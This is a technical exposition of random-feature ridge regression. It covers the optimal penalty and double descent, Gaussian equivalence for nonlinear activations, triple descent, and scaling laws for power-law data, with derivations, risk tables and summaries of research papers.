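The peak at p = n appears when the ridge penalty is small or zero. It disappears when the penalty is tuned optimally for each model size. Lin and Dobriban derive simple formulas for this case using an orthonormal W, which limits p to at most d. An orthonormal W can express the same functions as a Gaussian W of the same size, without distorting the inputs.

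### The best penalty

As in the ridgeless case, the share of the target that the features miss acts as extra label noise, which raises the noise variance to 1 − p/d + σ². What remains is ordinary ridge regression on p isotropic inputs. Let s run over the p eigenvalues of ZᵀZ/n. In each eigendirection the fit misses a fraction λ/(s + λ) of the signal and picks up some noise. Adding these errors gives

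risk = (1 − p/d) + (p/d) · mean of (λ² + λ\*s)/(s + λ)²

λ\* = (d/n)(1 − p/d + σ²)

The derivative of each fraction with respect to λ is 2(λ − λ\*)s/(s + λ)³, so the same penalty, λ\*, minimises the fraction for every direction, whatever its eigenvalue. λ\* is large for small models because they fail to capture most of the target.

At λ = λ\* the fraction simplifies to λ\*/(s + λ\*), which is the share of the signal that the fit misses. The risk is then the average missed share over all d directions. That average is also b, the square root of the squared bias. So at the best penalty

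risk = b and variance = b − b² = b(1 − b)

With q = d/n, the limiting value is

b = (q(1 − σ²) − 1 + √((q(1 + σ²) + 1)² − 4p/n)) / (2q)

The next table uses d = 2n and σ² = 0.1 again, now with an orthonormal W.

| p/n | λ\* | Squared bias at λ\* | Variance at λ\* | Risk at λ\* | Risk at λ = 0.1 | Risk as λ → 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.937 | 0.031 | 0.968 | 1.09 | 1.15 |
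| 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.842 | 0.076 | 0.918 | 1.24 | 1.60 |
| 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.713 | 0.132 | 0.844 | 1.31 | 6.40 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.680 | 0.145 | 0.824 | 1.26 | ∞ |
| 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.511 | 0.204 | 0.715 | 0.87 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.330 | 0.245 | 0.574 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

The tuned model beats predicting zero at every size. A constant penalty of 0.1 removes the infinite peak but leaves a hump, because it is far too small for most of these models. But the penalty does not have to equal λ\* exactly. At p = n, half of λ\* gives a risk of 0.850 and twice λ\* gives 0.843.

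In practice σ² is unknown, so λ\* has to come from validation data, generalised cross-validation or an estimate. In *Optimal ridge regularization revisited*, Timmermans and Alvarez (2026) estimate the signal and noise from one or two preliminary fits, then solve an equation for the penalty by iteration. On synthetic data the result was close to optimal over a wide range of sizes and noise levels.

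### What still rises and falls

At λ\*, both the risk and the squared bias fall as features or samples are added. The variance b(1 − b) can still have a hump, since it is largest when b = 1/2. As p grows from 0 to d, b falls from 1, and it reaches 1/2 before p = d only if d/n is below 2/(1 + 2σ²). The variance then peaks at

p/d = 1/2 + (d/n)(1 + 2σ²)/4

With σ² = 0.1 and n = d, the variance peaks at p = 0.8d. With unlimited data, it peaks at p = d/2, as Yang and colleagues found. In the table, b is still 0.574 at p = d, so the variance keeps rising up to p = d. Where there is a peak, adding features beyond it lowers both bias and variance.

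More data can also raise the variance. If p is at most d/2, b never falls below 1/2, and the variance grows with every added sample. The squared bias falls faster, so the total risk still falls. For larger p, the variance first rises with n and then falls.

The tuned penalty lowers variance mainly by shrinking the interaction between the data and the first layer, which causes most of the ridgeless peak.

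### No other method does better

Lin and Dobriban also prove that tuned ridge regression is asymptotically optimal when the inputs are Gaussian and θ is drawn from a Gaussian distribution with no preferred direction. The tuned readout approaches the Bayes estimator, which is the average of θ given these distributions, W, the features and the labels. The result assumes that the estimator has no access to the raw inputs, which would allow a better fit when p is below d.

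The risk equals b because the estimate is Bayes optimal. The error of a Bayes estimate is uncorrelated with the estimate, so the mean of f̂² equals the mean of f̂f\*. The average fitted weight vector is (1 − b)θ, so both means are 1 − b, and the risk is 1 − (1 − b) = b.

A random first layer has the same effect on the tuned fit as noisier training labels. Ridge regression on the raw inputs has the same tuned bias, variance and risk if the noise variance in the training labels rises from σ² to σ² + Δ, where

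Δ = (1 − p/d) · (q(1 + σ²) + 1 + √((q(1 + σ²) + 1)² − 4p/n)) / (2p/n)

In the example, Δ is 14.1 at p = 0.2n, 1.42 at p = n and zero at p = d. At p = n, using half as many features as inputs is therefore as harmful as raising the noise variance from 0.1 to 1.52.

### Tuned risk at finite sizes

Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, prove that the tuned risk never rises with p, for any finite n and d and any fixed θ. They assume Gaussian isotropic inputs and an orthonormal W. The argument is short when the risk is written as the average of λ\*/(s + λ\*) over d directions, with s = 0 for the d − p directions that the features miss. An extra feature cannot lower any of the ordered eigenvalues, and it reduces λ\*, so every term falls or stays the same. (The preprint's formula for the best penalty has a stray factor of d/p, but the proof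 works without it.)

A similar result holds for adding samples in ridge regression on the raw inputs. The proof works for any penalty at least half as large as the best one, so erring towards a large penalty is safe.

Their experiments went beyond these assumptions. With features of the form max(0, ·) and 500 images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, weakly penalised models showed double descent in p, but models with a tuned penalty did not. In five-layer convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100 with tuned weight decay, the test error fell almost steadily as width increased, and the best amount of weight decay changed with the width.

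The tuned risk can rise with more data if the noise differs between inputs. Nakkiran and colleagues construct an example with two inputs, where one appears in 98% of samples with an exact label and the other appears in 2% with a label of plus or minus 20. Going from one sample to two raises the error on new labels at the best λ from below 8.157 to above 8.179, of which 8 is unavoidable noise. The noisy input needs a heavy penalty and the clean one needs none, but ridge regression applies the same λ to both.

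At least in the proportional limit, the tuned risk of ordinary ridge regression never rises as samples are added, even when the inputs have unequal variances. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) prove this in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* for general input covariances, even when the test data come from a different distribution. For random features with a Gaussian W, the theorem of Ruben and colleagues shows that the tuned risk never rises as samples or features are added.

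### When the best penalty is zero or negative

In the orthonormal model, the best penalty λ\* is never negative, and it is zero only if p = d and the labels are noiseless. With unequal input variances, the best penalty can be negative. The readout formula still makes sense for a slightly negative λ, which enlarges the coefficients instead of shrinking them.

A negative λ can help because a fit with more inputs than samples behaves as if it had a positive penalty κ₁ even when λ is zero. If the signal lies mostly in high-variance directions, which are easy to learn, κ₁ may be larger than necessary, and a negative λ cancels part of it. *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) gives a formula for the same idea, in which the best penalty is the usual one minus an implicit penalty.

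For ordinary ridge regression, Patil and colleagues show that the best penalty is never negative if there are fewer inputs than samples, if the inputs are isotropic, or if the signal is evenly spread on average. The best penalty is negative when inputs outnumber samples, the signal is sufficiently aligned with the high-variance directions, and the noise is low.

In the earlier example, half of the directions have variance 1.9, half have variance 0.1, and n = d/2. If the whole signal lies in the high-variance half and there is no label noise, the formulas for ordinary ridge regression give a risk of 0.115 at λ = 0 and a minimum of 0.096 at λ = −0.04. A small amount of label noise removes the advantage of a negative penalty, since the best penalty becomes positive once σ² exceeds about 0.02.

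A change in the test distribution can make a negative penalty best even when samples outnumber inputs. On handwritten digits, Patil and colleagues found that the best penalty was 1.03 when the test set contained every digit and −0.48 when it left out 2, 3 and 4. Nonlinear features can also make a zero penalty best.

### Stopping early instead

Gradient descent started from zero fits the high-variance directions first. With tiny steps and suitably scaled time, it recovers a fraction 1 − exp(−st) of the least-squares coefficient by time t in a direction with eigenvalue s. Ridge regression recovers a fraction s/(s + λ). With λ = 1/t, both fractions are close to 1 for large s and close to st for small s, so stopping at time t has roughly the same effect as a penalty of 1/t.

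In the orthonormal example, the substitute does almost as well as the best ridge penalty. At p = n, integrating over the eigenvalue distribution gives a lowest risk of 0.827, at about t = 0.6, compared with 0.824 for the best penalty. The risk rises to 4.2 by t = 100 and keeps growing without bound.

Bodin and Macris (2021), in *Model, sample, and epoch-wise descents*, solved the full time course of training for nonlinear random features. They separate the time dependence from the random matrices and compute the matrix averages with a linear pencil of 13 × 13 blocks. The solution assumes that the relevant matrix quantities settle to fixed values, and its predictions agree with simulations. In an example with n = 3d and almost no penalty, the test error near p = n dips before the peak forms. Stopping between t = 1 and t = 10, in their units of time, gives a lower error than training to the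 end.

Stopping training at the wrong time can leave the test error high. For p = 2n, with noisy labels, a large random starting readout and a small penalty, Bodin and Macris found that the test error rises during training and falls again only much later.

### Plotting risk against the norm

In *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) measure model capacity by the squared norm of the fitted readout instead of by p. They divide the features by √p so that norms are comparable across model sizes. Without a penalty, the norm rises as p grows to the threshold and then falls, so the curve of risk against norm doubles back, forming two branches, neither of which shows double descent. The branch with p below n is typically U-shaped. On the branch with larger models, the risk increases linearly with the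 squared norm.

With isotropic inputs, a Gaussian W and d = 2n, the risk on the second branch equals the squared norm. For σ² = 0.1, a model with p = 2n has both a squared norm and a risk of 1.2, while a model with p = 0.71n has the same norm but a risk of 2.47. The norm alone therefore does not determine the risk. Wang and colleagues find more generally that the larger of two models with equal norm has the lower risk.

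Among unpenalised models past the threshold, a smaller norm goes with lower risk. Tuning λ reverses this relation. For ridge regression on isotropic inputs, Wang and colleagues show that the risk at the best penalty is 1 minus the squared norm. The same is true of the orthonormal model, because the squared norm of its readout is the mean of f̂², which is 1 − b. Larger tuned models therefore have larger norms and lower risk.

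The norm also depends on the labels, so it describes the result of a fit, not a capacity the modeller chose beforehand. Wang and colleagues do not claim the norm is the best measure. They prefer it to the degrees of freedom, because double descent still appears when risk is plotted against them, and to the effective number of parameters used by Curth and colleagues, which tracks variance but ignores bias.

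### Model size or poor regularisation?

In this model, poor regularisation causes the peak. The peak occurs where it does because an unpenalised fit is least stable at that size, and a roughly correct penalty removes it. Increasing the size has a separate benefit that remains after tuning. In the example, the tuned risk falls from 0.824 at p = n to 0.574 at p = 2n, and no penalty can make the smaller model match the larger one.

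The number of features also affects how much tuning matters. At p = 2n, leaving out the penalty raises the risk only from 0.574 to 0.60, while at p = n it makes the risk infinite. An unpenalised curve therefore exaggerates the second descent, since much of the apparent gain from extra features comes from a bad choice of λ doing less harm.

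## Nonlinear features and their Gaussian equivalent

The formulas so far are mostly for linear features. A neural network applies an activation function φ, so feature j is φ(wⱼ·x), where wⱼ is the j-th row of W. The risk still has an exact limit. In the proportional limit, a nonlinear feature affects ridge regression in the same way as a linear feature plus independent noise. Researchers call this replacement Gaussian equivalence.

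### Splitting the activation

For isotropic inputs, the number u = wⱼ·x that enters the activation is close to a standard Gaussian variable. With G for such a variable, define

μ₀ = E φ(G), μ₁ = E Gφ(G), μ⋆² = E φ(G)² − μ₀² − μ₁²

and write φ(u) = μ₀ + μ₁u + μ⋆r(u). The first two terms are the straight line that best fits φ in mean square. The remainder r(u) has mean zero, variance 1 and no correlation with u.

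For ReLU, φ(u) = max(0, u), the mean μ₀ is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. E[Gφ(G)] and E[φ(G)²] are both 1/2, because each integrand equals G² when G > 0 and zero otherwise. So μ₁ = 0.5 and μ⋆² = E[φ(G)²] − μ₀² − μ₁² ≈ 0.5 − 0.159 − 0.25 = 0.091.

| Activation | μ₁² | μ⋆² | μ₁²/μ⋆² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 1 | 0 | ∞ |
| tanh | 0.367 | 0.027 | 13.4 |
| ReLU | 0.25 | 0.091 | 2.75 |
| Absolute value | 0 | 0.363 | 0 |

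The constant μ₀ shifts every feature by the same amount. It affects a single direction in feature space and does not appear in the limiting risk.

### Why the remainder acts as noise

Once W is drawn, the remainder is a deterministic function of x, but it acts as noise because the remainders of different features are almost uncorrelated.

Suppose wⱼ and wₖ have length 1 and inner product c. For Gaussian inputs, the linear parts of features j and k have covariance μ₁²c. The covariance of the remainders is a power series in c that starts at c². For two random rows, c is about 1/√d, so the covariance of the linear parts is of order 1/√d and that of the remainders is of order 1/d.

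Both are small, but there are p features, and small correlations can add up. A symmetric p × p matrix of independent random entries of size s has eigenvalues up to about 2s√p. With p proportional to d, entries of size 1/√d give eigenvalues of order 1, while entries of size 1/d give eigenvalues that vanish. (The average of c² is 1/d rather than zero, but this only changes μ₀ slightly.) Apart from the constant, the covariance of the features is therefore close to μ₁²WWᵀ + μ⋆²I. The surrogate features

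μ₀ + μ₁Wx + μ⋆g

have the same covariance, where g is a list of p independent standard Gaussian numbers, drawn afresh for every input.

A nonlinear target simplifies in a similar way. There are about d²/2 products of two input coordinates, far too many to learn when the number of samples or features is proportional to d. So the model learns only the linear part of the target, and the rest acts as label noise.

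### The limiting risk

Mei and Montanari calculated the risk directly, without first replacing the features. They draw inputs uniformly from a sphere of radius √d and the rows of W from a sphere of radius 1, which in high dimensions is almost the same as drawing them from Gaussians. The activation may have kinks, and may even grow exponentially. The target is a linear function plus a random nonlinear one of variance F². For a fixed penalty, as n, p and d grow in proportion, the risk converges to

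𝓑 + (σ² + F²)𝓥 + F²

The factors 𝓑 and 𝓥 depend only on p/d, n/d, μ₁²/μ⋆² and the penalty divided by μ⋆². F² appears twice because the nonlinear part acts as noise in the training labels and also adds error that the model cannot remove.

To test this, Mei and Montanari simulated ReLU features with n = 300 and d = 100. One target was x₁ plus label noise of variance 0.5. The other two had no label noise but added a nonlinear term of the same variance to x₁, either (x₁² − 1)/2 or x₁x₂/√2. The three test-error curves nearly coincided. The theorem requires the nonlinear part of the target to be random, so the agreement for these fixed targets suggests that the formula holds more widely.

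The theorem expresses 𝓑 and 𝓥 through two coupled equations for complex functions, followed by long polynomials. The coupled equations reduce to one equation for the effective penalty κ. Let

J = 1/(1 + κ) + (μ⋆²/μ₁²)/κ

Then, with λ scaled as in the earlier sections,

λ = μ₁²κ(p/d − J)(1 − (d/n)J)

and κ is the largest solution. For μ₁ = 1 and μ⋆ = 0, this is the earlier equation for linear features. The average fit again misses a fraction b = κ/(1 + κ) of the linear signal.

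As λ goes to zero, J tends to min(n, p)/d, which gives a quadratic for κ. For a linear target, the ridgeless risk is then

- (b + σ²p/n)/(1 − p/n) if p is below n
- R + (b + σ²)·n/(p − n) if p is above n

where R = (b² + γσ²)/(1 − γ) and γ = (d/n)(1 − b)². Above the threshold, neither b nor R depends on p, so R is the risk of an infinitely wide network.

These formulas are for the limit in which the dimensions grow first and the penalty then shrinks to zero. Mei and Montanari conjecture that the minimum-norm fit with zero penalty has the same limit.

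### The peak at p = n returns

With linear features, the risk has no peak at p = n when there are more samples than inputs. The next table has three samples per input (n = 3d) and no penalty.

| p/n | Linear features, σ² = 0.1 | ReLU, σ² = 0.1 | ReLU, σ² = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 2.53 | 1.63 |
| 1.1 | 0.05 | 2.51 | 1.48 |
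| 2 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| ∞ | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The ReLU columns show the full double descent curve, even though the inputs are isotropic. The peak at p = n is infinite with or without label noise, and Mei and Montanari's simulations of the noiseless case follow the predicted curve closely.

The difference follows from the equation for κ. With linear features, J = 1/(1 + κ) cannot exceed 1. If n and p both exceed d, neither bracket can vanish, so κ goes to zero with λ and nothing special happens at p = n. With a nonlinear activation, J grows without limit as κ shrinks, so one of the brackets always reaches zero before κ does. The matrix XWᵀ has rank at most d, but the remainder raises the rank of Z to the smaller of n and p, so the model can fit arbitrary labels exactly once p reaches n.

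The noise in the features also explains why the peak appears even without label noise. With unlimited data, d linear features fit a linear target perfectly, but d ReLU features leave a risk of 0.45. Adding features lowers this risk, to 0.04 at p = 10d, because their noise partly averages out. At p = n = 3d, the features still leave 0.145 of the target's variance unexplained, which disturbs the fit as label noise with variance 0.145 would.

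Mei and Montanari average over the label noise alone and prove that, without a penalty, both bias and variance fall steadily past the threshold. In their plots for positive penalties proportional to p, the lowest risk also occurs when p is much larger than n.

### A ridge penalty built into the activation

In a very wide network, the remainder acts as a ridge penalty. The predictions of ridge regression depend on the features only through their inner products. Divided by p, the inner product of the features of two different inputs x and x′ is about

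μ₀² + μ₁²(x·x′)/d

The noise does not contribute, because it is independent between inputs. The inner product of an input's features with themselves has an extra term, μ⋆². Adding a constant to the diagonal of the table of inner products is exactly what a ridge penalty does. So even with λ near zero, the wide network behaves like ridge regression on the raw inputs with a penalty of

(d/n)·(μ⋆²/μ₁²)

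For ReLU with n = 3d, this is 0.12.

For isotropic inputs, the best penalty in ordinary ridge regression is (d/n)σ². The penalty built into the activation is therefore optimal when the signal-to-noise ratio 1/σ² equals μ₁²/μ⋆². If the ratio is higher, the built-in penalty is too strong and the best nonnegative λ is zero. If it is lower, adding an explicit penalty helps.

Mei and Montanari proved that such a critical ratio exists. Their expression for it includes n/d but simplifies to μ₁²/μ⋆², which is 2.75 for ReLU at any sample size. The formal proposition in the preprint swaps the two cases, but the discussion states them correctly. For a nonlinear target, σ² in this comparison includes F².

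Although a vanishing λ is best, regularisation is still useful, and the activation supplies it, though not necessarily in the right amount. With n = 3d and σ² = 0.1, the infinitely wide ReLU network has a risk of 0.060, compared with 0.050 for ordinary least squares on the raw inputs and 0.047 for ridge regression on the same inputs with the best penalty. At the critical noise level, σ² = 0.363, the ReLU network matches the best ridge penalty with a risk of 0.145, compared with 0.182 for least squares.

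The same calculation applies to Rahimi and Recht's random Fourier features. If the frequencies ω have entries of variance 1/d, the average of cos(ω·(x − x′)) is the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2d)). In high dimensions, every input has squared length close to d, so the kernel is about e⁻¹(1 + x·x′/d) for two different inputs and 1 for an input with itself. Here e⁻¹ corresponds to μ₁² and 1 − 2e⁻¹ to μ⋆², and the critical signal-to-noise ratio is 1.39. Despite its flexibility, Gaussian kernel regression therefore amounts to linear ridge regression in the proportional limit. Lower frequencies make the kernel more nearly linear and weaken the built-in penalty. If the variance falls to 1/(4d), the critical ratio rises to 7.3.

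### Two kinds of overfitting

The built-in penalty also affects how the test error changes as the training set grows while the model stays the same size. Linear regression without a penalty has a peak in test error at n = d, and a nonlinear model has one at n = p. d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli (2020) showed in *Triple descent and the Two Kinds of Overfitting* that a single model can have both peaks.

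With p = 10d, no ridge penalty and very noisy labels (σ² = 5), the formulas above give tanh features a risk of 4.0 at n = d/2, 7.6 at n = d and 4.4 at n = 3d, before the risk climbs to infinity at n = 10d. Unlike the peak at n = 10d, the peak at n = d comes entirely from label noise, as it does with linear features. The built-in penalty keeps this peak finite, so it is high only when the activation is close to linear. With ReLU features, the risk rises from 2.2 to 3.1 to 3.8 at the same three sample sizes, with no separate peak at n = d.

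With p = 10d and strong noise, the earlier peak was visible only when the linear part made up more than about 80% of the activation's variance. That share is 93% for tanh and 73% for ReLU. (The paper gives 50% for ReLU because it counts the constant μ₀ as part of the nonlinearity.) A much wider ReLU network, with p = 100d, does have a low peak at n = d, where the risk is 2.5, compared with 1.9 at n = d/2 and 1.8 at n = 3d.

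The name "triple descent" is a slight exaggeration, as d'Ascoli and colleagues admit, because the error usually does not fall before the first peak.

Averaging ten networks with different first layers, or adding a small penalty, lowered the peak at n = p but hardly changed the one at n = d. An infinite ensemble has the same risk R as an infinitely wide network, and R still peaks at n = d. A small explicit penalty makes little difference there because the built-in penalty is already larger.

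Fully trained networks with three layers of weights showed the same two peaks on Gaussian inputs. The peak at n = d formed early in training, and the peak at n = p formed only later. Random tanh features also kept both peaks when downscaled MNIST digits replaced the Gaussian inputs. But networks trained on CIFAR-10 had a broad region of overfitting at n below d instead of a clear peak at n = d.

### What researchers have proved

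Matching covariances make Gaussian equivalence plausible but do not prove it. Mei and Montanari proved it for ridge regression by calculating the limiting risk, which is the same for the surrogate features as for the real ones. Other losses, such as the logistic loss used in classification, need a different argument because they have no closed formula for the readout.

Goldt and colleagues took the first step in *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks* (2020). They showed that if the readout β is fixed in advance and W satisfies certain balance conditions, the target's linear signal θ·x and the prediction β·φ(Wx) at a random input become jointly Gaussian as the dimensions grow. Their means and covariances are those of the surrogate. A trained readout, however, is not fixed in advance, because it depends on the training inputs.

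Dhifallah and Lu (2020), in *A Precise Performance Analysis of Learning with Random Features*, assumed the equivalence holds for all readouts at once. From this conjecture they derived exact training and test errors for a broad family of convex losses, expressed through the solution of a four-variable optimisation problem. Simulations with 400 inputs agreed closely with these predictions. In one example, with the logistic loss, noiseless binary labels and n = 3d, the test error peaked at p ≈ 0.4n instead of p = n. A classifier only has to put each training point on the correct side of a boundary, so it can reach zero training error with fewer than n features.

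In *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, Hu and Lu (2020) then proved the equivalence for smooth convex losses. They replace the nonlinear feature vectors of the training samples with Gaussian ones, one sample at a time, and use a leave-one-out argument for each replacement to show that all n together barely change the minimum of the fitting objective.

The proof assumes Gaussian inputs and weights, a strongly convex penalty, and an odd activation with three bounded derivatives. These conditions cover tanh but not ReLU, though Hu and Lu's ReLU simulations with 200 inputs and 600 samples also matched the surrogate.

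### Where the equivalence fails

If n and p grow like d² instead of d, the model has enough samples and features to learn products of two inputs, so the quadratic part of the activation carries signal and no longer acts as independent noise. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies this case. The natural fix is to give the surrogate a separate Gaussian term for the quadratic part and treat only the cubic and higher parts as noise.

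The repaired surrogate still fails for some targets. If the target depends on x only through one direction u, the fitted model learns a multiple of (u·x)² − 1, which is skewed and so not Gaussian. If the target's quadratic part is spread over many directions, it is a sum of many small terms and is close to Gaussian.

Wen and colleagues simulated one target of each kind with ReLU features, 50 inputs and 1,250 samples. The Gaussian surrogate gives the same prediction for both targets. This prediction was right for the spread-out target whatever the loss, but for the single-direction target only when the training and test losses were both squared errors. Squared errors depend only on means and covariances, which the surrogate matches, whereas classification error depends on the whole distribution.

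Wen and colleagues correct the surrogate by keeping the few directions that matter to the target unchanged and replacing everything else with Gaussians. They prove that this gives the right training and test errors for polynomial activations under technical conditions, including that the linear part μ₁ shrinks slowly as d grows.

The equivalence can also fail when the weights or the data have too much structure. If two rows of W are nearly parallel, their remainders are nearly identical and cannot act as independent noise. Training the first layer can align many rows in this way. For clustered data, Wen and colleagues cite work on inputs drawn from a mixture of Gaussians, where a single Gaussian with the same covariance can give the wrong risk if the target's weight vector is correlated with the data or the clusters differ in covariance.

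*Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* gives a more general criterion for convex losses when the number of samples is proportional to the number of features. The prediction at a new input behaves like m·x plus independent Gaussian noise, where x is now the feature vector and m is the average fitted weight vector. The prediction is therefore Gaussian only if m·x is. For clustered data, m·x is often not Gaussian, because m tends to point roughly from one cluster centre towards the other, so the values of m·x form two groups. In an example with two classes of MNIST digits, the Gaussian surrogate mispredicted the classifier's performance, while the corrected distribution matched the observed predictions.

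By the same analysis, the risk of ridge regression with a linear target depends only on the mean and covariance of the features, even where individual predictions are far from Gaussian. The paper illustrates this with features whose values cluster around two points. The Gaussian surrogate predicted the risk correctly for the squared loss, but became wrong once the training loss included some absolute error. The general criterion depends on a conjecture that extends a theorem about Gaussian matrices to other kinds of data.

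## Power-law data and scaling laws

With isotropic inputs, unlimited data and no label noise, the ridgeless risk falls linearly, as 1 − p/d. The errors of large neural networks usually follow power laws instead, so each doubling of the model or the data set multiplies the error by the same factor. Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, used random features to study where such laws come from. They found that the variances of the principal directions in CIFAR-10 images, and in Wikipedia text that a language model had converted to vectors, followed a power law over a few orders of magnitude, starting from about the tenth direction. When the inputs have this property, the model's risk also follows a power law.

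### From input variances to risk

Suppose direction k has variance k^(−α) with α above 1, and that d is far larger than n and p. The ridgeless fit sets the effective penalty κ so that the degrees of freedom df₁ equal m, the smaller of n and p. Since df₁ roughly counts the directions with variance above κ, and there are κ^(−1/α) of those, κ must fall as m^(−α). Replacing the sum in df₁ by an integral gives the constant:

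κ = (c/m)^α, where c = (π/α)/sin(π/α)

If θ is evenly spread over the directions, the risk with p features and unlimited data is proportional to κ·df₁ = κp, and therefore to p^(1−α). Call this risk M(p). For finite n, the earlier formulas give

- M(p)/(1 − p/n) if p is below n
- M(n)/(1 − n/p) if p is above n

The risk falls as p^(1−α) when features are scarce and as n^(1−α) when data are scarce. With α = 1.5 the exponent is −0.5, so doubling the scarce resource multiplies the risk by 0.71. If the risk is scaled so that predicting zero has a risk of 1, M is 0.143 at 100 features, 0.101 at 200 and 0.072 at 400, so quadrupling the features halves the error.

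The exponent comes from the tail of the variances. A fit that captured the m strongest directions perfectly and ignored the rest would have a risk equal to the remaining variance, which also falls as m^(1−α). For α = 1.5, the risk with random features is about 1.9 times as large.

Adding more of the plentiful resource helps much less. With p fixed, the risk approaches a plateau at M(p), and the excess above the plateau shrinks as 1/n for any α. The power law also ends once n and p both exceed d, since a noiseless linear target can then be learned exactly. Nonlinear features can extend the power law past this point. Maloney and colleagues found that a random linear map of CIFAR-10's 3,072 pixel values added no new directions, while a random ReLU layer extended the power law well beyond 3,072, with a slightly smaller exponent.

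These formulas still have the peak at p = n. For models with a tuned penalty, Maloney and colleagues propose

risk ≈ L₀(1/n + 1/p)^(α−1)

and find a close match in simulations. The formulas for the effective penalty show that this expression is exact at α = 2. At α = 1.5 and n = p it is about 9% too low: the tuned risk is 1.55M(n), not 1.41M(n). Either way, growing n and p in proportion is the efficient choice. At n = p, an infinite number of extra features would lower the risk by only 35%, while doubling both n and p lowers it by 29%.

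The ridge penalty is essential when the labels are noisy. Without it, df₂ in an infinitely wide model is a fixed fraction 1 − 1/α of n, so the noise adds (α − 1)σ² to the risk no matter how large n is.

### Easy and hard targets

A target is easier to learn if more of it lies in the high-variance directions. Researchers describe this by assuming that direction k contributes an amount proportional to k^(−1−2αr) to the target's variance, where r is the source exponent and α is the capacity exponent. An evenly spread θ corresponds to r = (α − 1)/(2α), which is 1/6 for α = 1.5. If r exceeds 1/2, the squared norm of θ stays finite even with infinitely many directions.

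Let D = κ^(−1/α) be the approximate number of directions the fit captures. D cannot exceed n or p, and a larger ridge penalty lowers it. Up to constants, and away from the peak at p = n, the results in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* amount to

risk ≈ D^(−2α·min(r, 1)) + D^(1−2α·min(r, 1/2))/p + σ²D/n

The first term is the error from the part of the target that an infinitely wide model would fail to fit. Its decay rate stops improving once r reaches 1, because the fit shrinks even the strongest directions by a fraction proportional to κ, which adds a squared error of order κ² = D^(−2α). The second term comes from the randomness of the first layer, and the third from label noise.

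Take a noiseless ridgeless model with more features than samples, so that D = n. If r is at most 1/2, the first two terms fall at the same rate apart from the factor n/p, and the finite width matters only when n is a sizeable fraction of p. If r is above 1/2, the second term falls more slowly and takes over at about

n ≈ p^(1/(1 + 2α·min(r − 1/2, 1/2)))

For α = 1.5 and r = 1 or more, the crossover comes at about p^0.4 samples. With 10,000 features, that is roughly 40 samples, far below the interpolation threshold. Doubling the data divides the risk by about 8 before the crossover but by only 1.4 after it, even though features still far outnumber samples. In a simulation with 1,000 features, most of the error past the crossover did come from the choice of W, so averaging several networks would remove it.

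### Error bounds and the number of features needed

The proportional limit is poorly suited to scaling laws, which track how the risk shrinks towards zero across different finite sizes. An approximation with an error of 1/√n would be useless for a risk of n^(−3), because the error would be much larger than the risk.

Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz (2024), in *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression*, proved a bound on the relative error instead. In typical settings, the actual risk differs from the formula by a fraction of order 1/√n + 1/√p, up to logarithms, with high probability. The bound does not depend on d, which may be infinite, and it covers nonlinear features if one replaces the input variances with those of the feature map's principal directions. It requires a penalty that is not too small and an assumption about how tightly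 quadratic forms of the features concentrate. Defilippis and colleagues acknowledge that many nonlinear features violate this assumption, but their formula matched experiments with 300 Fashion-MNIST images.

The formula determines how many features are enough when labels are noisy. Capturing more directions reduces the first term of the risk but increases the error from noise. These effects balance when the number of captured directions, D, is n^(1/(1 + 2αr)), for r up to 1, and the risk then falls as n^(−2αr/(1 + 2αr)). No method can achieve a better rate for all targets of this difficulty. The number of features must be large enough to keep the second term of the risk below this level.

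For α = 1.5, ignoring constants and logarithms, the rates are

| Source exponent r | Noiseless, few features | Noiseless, few samples | Noisy, best penalty | Features needed for the best noisy rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/6 (evenly spread θ) | p^(−0.5) | n^(−0.5) | n^(−0.33) | n^0.67 |
| 1/2 | p^(−1.5) | n^(−1.5) | n^(−0.6) | n^0.4 |
| 1 | p^(−1.5) | n^(−3) | n^(−0.75) | n^0.625 |

The number of features needed is lowest at r = 1/2. Harder targets need more because the fit has to capture more directions. Easier targets also need more, because the error from the random first layer has to shrink to match a faster rate. With a million samples and r = 1/2, about 250 features suffice, whereas an earlier upper bound by Rudi and Rosasco gave about 4,000.

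### When computing time is the limit

Ridge regression solves for the best readout directly, so these results don't account for the compute used in training. Paquette, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, trained the readout of the linear model by stochastic gradient descent, using each sample once. They studied which model size gives the lowest risk for a given compute C, defined as the number of samples times p. At fixed C, a larger model gets fewer training steps.

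When θ is evenly spread, t steps of gradient descent learn the directions with variance above about 1/t, and there are t^(1/α) of these. The model can represent about p directions, so choosing p ≈ t^(1/α) wastes neither steps nor features. Then C = tp = p^(α+1), which gives the first row of the next table. The other rows cover easier targets, where two other effects appear. The random first layer spreads a little of each strong direction over many weak ones, which are slow to learn, and the randomness of individual gradient steps adds noise.

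| Source exponent, for α above 1 | Main obstacle | Best p | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r below 1/2 | Too few features | C^(1/(α+1)) | C^(−2αr/(α+1)) |
| r from 1/2 to 1 − 1/(2α) | Distortion by the first layer | C^(1−α/(2αr+1)) | C^(−2αr/(2αr+1)) |
| r above 1 − 1/(2α) | Gradient noise and distortion | C^(1/2) | C^(−1+1/(2α)) |

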